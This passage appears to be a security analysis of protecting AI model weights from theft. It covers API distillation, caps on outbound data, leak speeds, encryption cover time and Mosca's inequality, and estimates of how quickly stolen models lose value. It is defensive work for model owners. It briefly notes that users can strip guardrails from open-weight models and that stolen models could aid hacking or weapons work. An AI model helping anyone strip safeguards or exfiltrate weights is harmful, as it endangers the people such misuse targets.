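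Brown and colleagues note that models trained in this way typically perform significantly worse than the original. Rinberg and colleagues still expect that someone with large-scale access can gradually reproduce much of a model's behaviour and reduce its commercial value. They recommend limiting how many questions each customer can ask and how much the service reveals about the probabilities behind its answers. A competitor can spread the questions over many accounts, so these limits also depend on checking who the customers are.

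Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs among the things to protect, partly because a thief could use them for distillation. A company that keeps its best model for its own researchers can store those outputs on the same closed network, but a company that sells answers to the public has to send them to anyone who pays, including competitors it hasn't identified.

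## When a leak is too slow to matter

A thief who copies model weights through a tight cap on outbound data may need months or years. In a vault, months of delay without an alarm would achieve nothing, because the jewels would be worth as much at the end as at the start. Model weights lose value as newer models appear, so delay can protect them even if no alarm ever sounds. This works when

copying time > useful life

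where useful life is the period during which a stolen copy is still worth having, or still dangerous. If the file is S gigabytes and its useful life is L days, the owner has to keep the outflow below S/L gigabytes a day. For a model as large as DeepSeek's 865-gigabyte V4-Pro and a useful life of one year, that is about 2.4 gigabytes a day. If the thief can compress the weights tenfold, it is 0.24.

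The draft SL5 standard relies on this reasoning when it calls for a bandwidth limit that works even if nobody detects the theft. Thiergart and colleagues don't say how long copying should take, and they list the exact limits among their open questions. To set the limit, a company has to estimate how long its model will be worth stealing.

That estimate may turn out to be wrong after a theft has begun. Suppose an owner caps outbound data at 5 gigabytes a day, so that copying a 1,000-gigabyte model takes 200 days. After 150 days, competitors are catching up more slowly than expected, and the owner now thinks the model will stay valuable for 400 days in total. A thief who started on the first day would already have 750 gigabytes. To make the last 250 gigabytes take another 250 days, the owner has to lower the cap to 1 gigabyte a day, even if there is no thief, because the owner can't be sure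 of that. A cap of 2.5 gigabytes a day from the start would have been enough.

### Fast, intermediate and slow leaks

Rinberg and colleagues divide leaks into three groups by speed. A fast leak is over before people can intervene. An intermediate one lasts days or weeks, which gives staff a chance to detect and stop it. A slow one takes months or years, and the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of it. The examples in the table are for a 1,000-gigabyte model.

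| Speed | Example | Copying time | What can stop the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10,000 servers each send a different part at one gigabit per second | 0.8 seconds | A barrier already in place, or automatic disconnection |
| Intermediate | A cap of 50 GB a day | 20 days | An alarm and a response before the copy is complete |
| Slow | A cap of 1 GB a day | 1,000 days | The model's loss of value, even without an alarm |

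In the intermediate case, as with a vault, defenders must detect and stop the theft before it finishes, but the time available is measured in days rather than seconds. Lowering the cap turns a fast leak into an intermediate one, and lowering it further turns that into a slow one.

A detector can also slow a thief down without catching anyone. If it reliably flags large leaks, the thief must either copy slowly enough to escape notice or be caught. The thief's practical limit is then the fastest speed the detector would miss, which may be far below the cap. Rinberg and colleagues designed their check on a model's answers to slow thieves in this way.

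The check delays a thief by about 200 days, and whether that is enough depends on the model. Few models become worthless on a particular date, so it helps to compare what the model will still be worth after the delay with the cost of stealing it. Suppose a new model is worth $100 million to a thief, its value halves every 120 days, and stealing it costs $20 million. After 200 days the copy is still worth about $31 million, so the theft is profitable. It stops being profitable after about 279 days, which is the model's useful life for that thief. The useful life would be longer for a government willing to lose money on the theft.

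### Cover time and stored copies

Cryptographers have long planned for secrets that expire. They call the period for which a message must stay secret its cover time, and a cipher is good enough if breaking it takes longer than that. An order to attack at dawn needs a cover time of hours. Individual answers to the US census need 72 years, because the government keeps them confidential for that long.

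A cap and a cipher both delay a thief, but a cipher's protection is easier to lose. Under a cap, the part of the model the thief doesn't yet have is still on the owner's machines, and a faster computer won't get it out any sooner. A thief who has copied an encrypted file already has all of it, so a faster computer or a new mathematical method could end the delay at any time.

A thief who steals an encrypted model can keep the file on a private computer until the key leaks or the cipher fails. Nobody will notice an attempt to open it or be there to stop it. Re-encrypting the original with a new key doesn't protect the stolen copy, which the old key still opens. The owner therefore has to guard the old key for as long as the model is worth having, or destroy every copy of that key.

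*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that some attackers are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. The main worry has been quantum computers, which could break the public-key methods that two computers use to agree on a key over an open network. Quantum computers would also weaken the ciphers that protect stored files, but probably not break them if the keys are long. A company is therefore more exposed if a thief records a whole transfer of weights between two sites, including the messages that set up the key, than if the thief copies an encrypted file from storage.

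Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that anyone with long-term secrets must change their encryption well before such a computer exists. Mosca's inequality gives the condition for being too late:

x + y > z

Here x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the change will take, and z is how many years until attackers can break the present encryption. If x and y add up to more than z, attackers will be able to read some of the data while it must still be secret.

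Matishak and Martin report that US government agencies have until 2035 to finish changing their encryption, so y is about nine years for an agency that uses all of that time. Suppose its files stay sensitive for ten years (x) and a computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 2040, 14 years from now (z). Then x + y is 19 years, five more than z. The files at risk are those the agency sends between 2030 and 2035, because they will still be sensitive when attackers can read them.

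Model weights do better in this calculation if their useful life is short. If they are useful for one year and changing the encryption takes six months, x + y is only 1.5 years.

But z can shrink suddenly. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used across the internet (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward the change to their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. This shortens y and so protects data they send later, but it can't protect an encrypted file that somebody has already copied, because only x and z matter for that file.

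The replacement methods are not certain to last either. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers published by Anthropic. One gives new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of the new encryption standards, although an attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of the same family of methods. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in that family. This lower confidence matters little for a secret with a cover time of one year, but more for one that has to last decades.

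### How quickly models lose their lead

A thief gains much less from stealing a company's model once an equally good open-weight model, which anyone can download for free, is available. The time between the two models' releases is therefore a rough guide to how long the company's weights stay valuable to a thief.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each major open-weight model, he found when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind.

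His figures also show how quickly one leading model fell behind. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. On 4 November, less than five months after Fable 5's release, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than every proprietary model before Fable 5.1. In Brown and colleagues' example of a theft with compression, copying takes 187.5 days. A thief who needed that long and started copying Fable 5 on its release day would have finished in mid-December, almost six weeks after a higher-scoring model became free to download.

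Other estimates of the average delay are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months, based on its index of general ability. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found a delay of about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the delay had grown slightly since the previous October, so it is not steadily shrinking.

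An index averages many abilities, so a model that has lost its overall lead may still be ahead in the one a thief wants. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that open-weight models lag further in hacking and related skills than Epoch AI had found overall. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag in the same area at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

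All these figures are measured from a model's release, but a thief can start copying as soon as training ends. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model privately for six months, and an open-weight equal appears four months after release, the useful life is ten months. A theft that took 187.5 days would still give the thief almost four months with the model before anyone could download an equal.

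A stolen model's useful life also depends on whether other companies keep releasing their weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If such releases stopped, a stolen model would keep its value until the thief could train an equal one or buy access to one.

### Commercial, strategic and misuse value

A stolen model can be worth money, help a country or company catch up, or help someone cause harm. Each kind of value lasts for a different length of time, so each needs a different cap. The table applies S/L to a 1,000-gigabyte model. The year of private use and the ten years for defences are assumptions.

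| What the thief wants | When the stolen copy stops adding much | Useful life | Cap must be below | Cap if the thief compresses tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To sell the model's services | An open-weight equal appears | 4 months | 8.2 GB a day | 0.82 GB a day |
| To break into computers | An open-weight equal in hacking appears | 6.5 months | 5.1 GB a day | 0.51 GB a day |
| To speed up AI research | An open-weight equal appears after a year of private use | 16 months | 2.1 GB a day | 0.21 GB a day |
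| To cause harm that no open-weight model can help with | Defences catch up | 10 years | 0.27 GB a day | 0.027 GB a day |

The argument that a stolen model is useful only briefly is strongest for its commercial value. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two Chinese open-weight models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that raised Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. Mozilla found the best open-weight model three points behind the leading proprietary one on another index, at 60% of the price. A thief selling a stolen model's services would have to compete with those prices without the owner finding out.

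A stolen model that is a year old would add little ability even for a country whose own best model is two years behind, because that country can already download a model about four months behind the best. The stolen copy might still contain clues about how its owner built it. The case for lasting strategic value is much stronger if the owner has kept the model private and nobody has published anything comparable.

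A model that speeds up AI research is harder to protect by delay, because a short period of use could repay the theft. If it makes the thief's research n times as fast, and the thief has it w weeks before an equal is available, then

extra progress = (n − 1) × w weeks

With research five times as fast and a lead of six weeks, the thief gains 24 weeks of progress, which may be enough to build a better model. After that, it no longer matters that the stolen copy is out of date. The real gain would probably be smaller, because running the model and testing its ideas take computing power that the thief may not have. Even so, an owner who sets the cap slightly too high may lose a large part of a research lead, compared with a few weeks of sales in the commercial case.

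This is a serious problem for the draft SL5 standard, because its main use case is a company close to fully automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get more of its model's value from internal research than from customers. The company would have less reason to release the model, so the model's useful life could be much longer than four months.

Misuse value doesn't depend on whether a model is the best. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's network today can still do so after a better one comes out, unless the hospital has improved its defences. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If some hospitals take three years to prepare, a thief who needs 200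 days to copy a model will still have almost two and a half years to use it against them.

The theft itself may add to the danger for a shorter time. Semafor notes that users can remove the guardrails from open-weight models. Once an equally capable open-weight model appears, attackers can use that instead, so hospitals remain in danger but the stolen copy makes little difference. On Barry's figures, such a model would appear after six or seven months.

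This argument fails for abilities that nobody publishes. Suppose a model could give expert help with a biological weapon, and every developer of open-weight models withheld that ability. A stolen copy would then stay dangerous until vaccines, screening and other defences had caught up, which might take a decade. With tenfold compression, the cap in the table is 27 megabytes a day. At two bytes per token, that allows about 27,000 answers of 500 tokens each, which might be enough for a research group but not for a public service.
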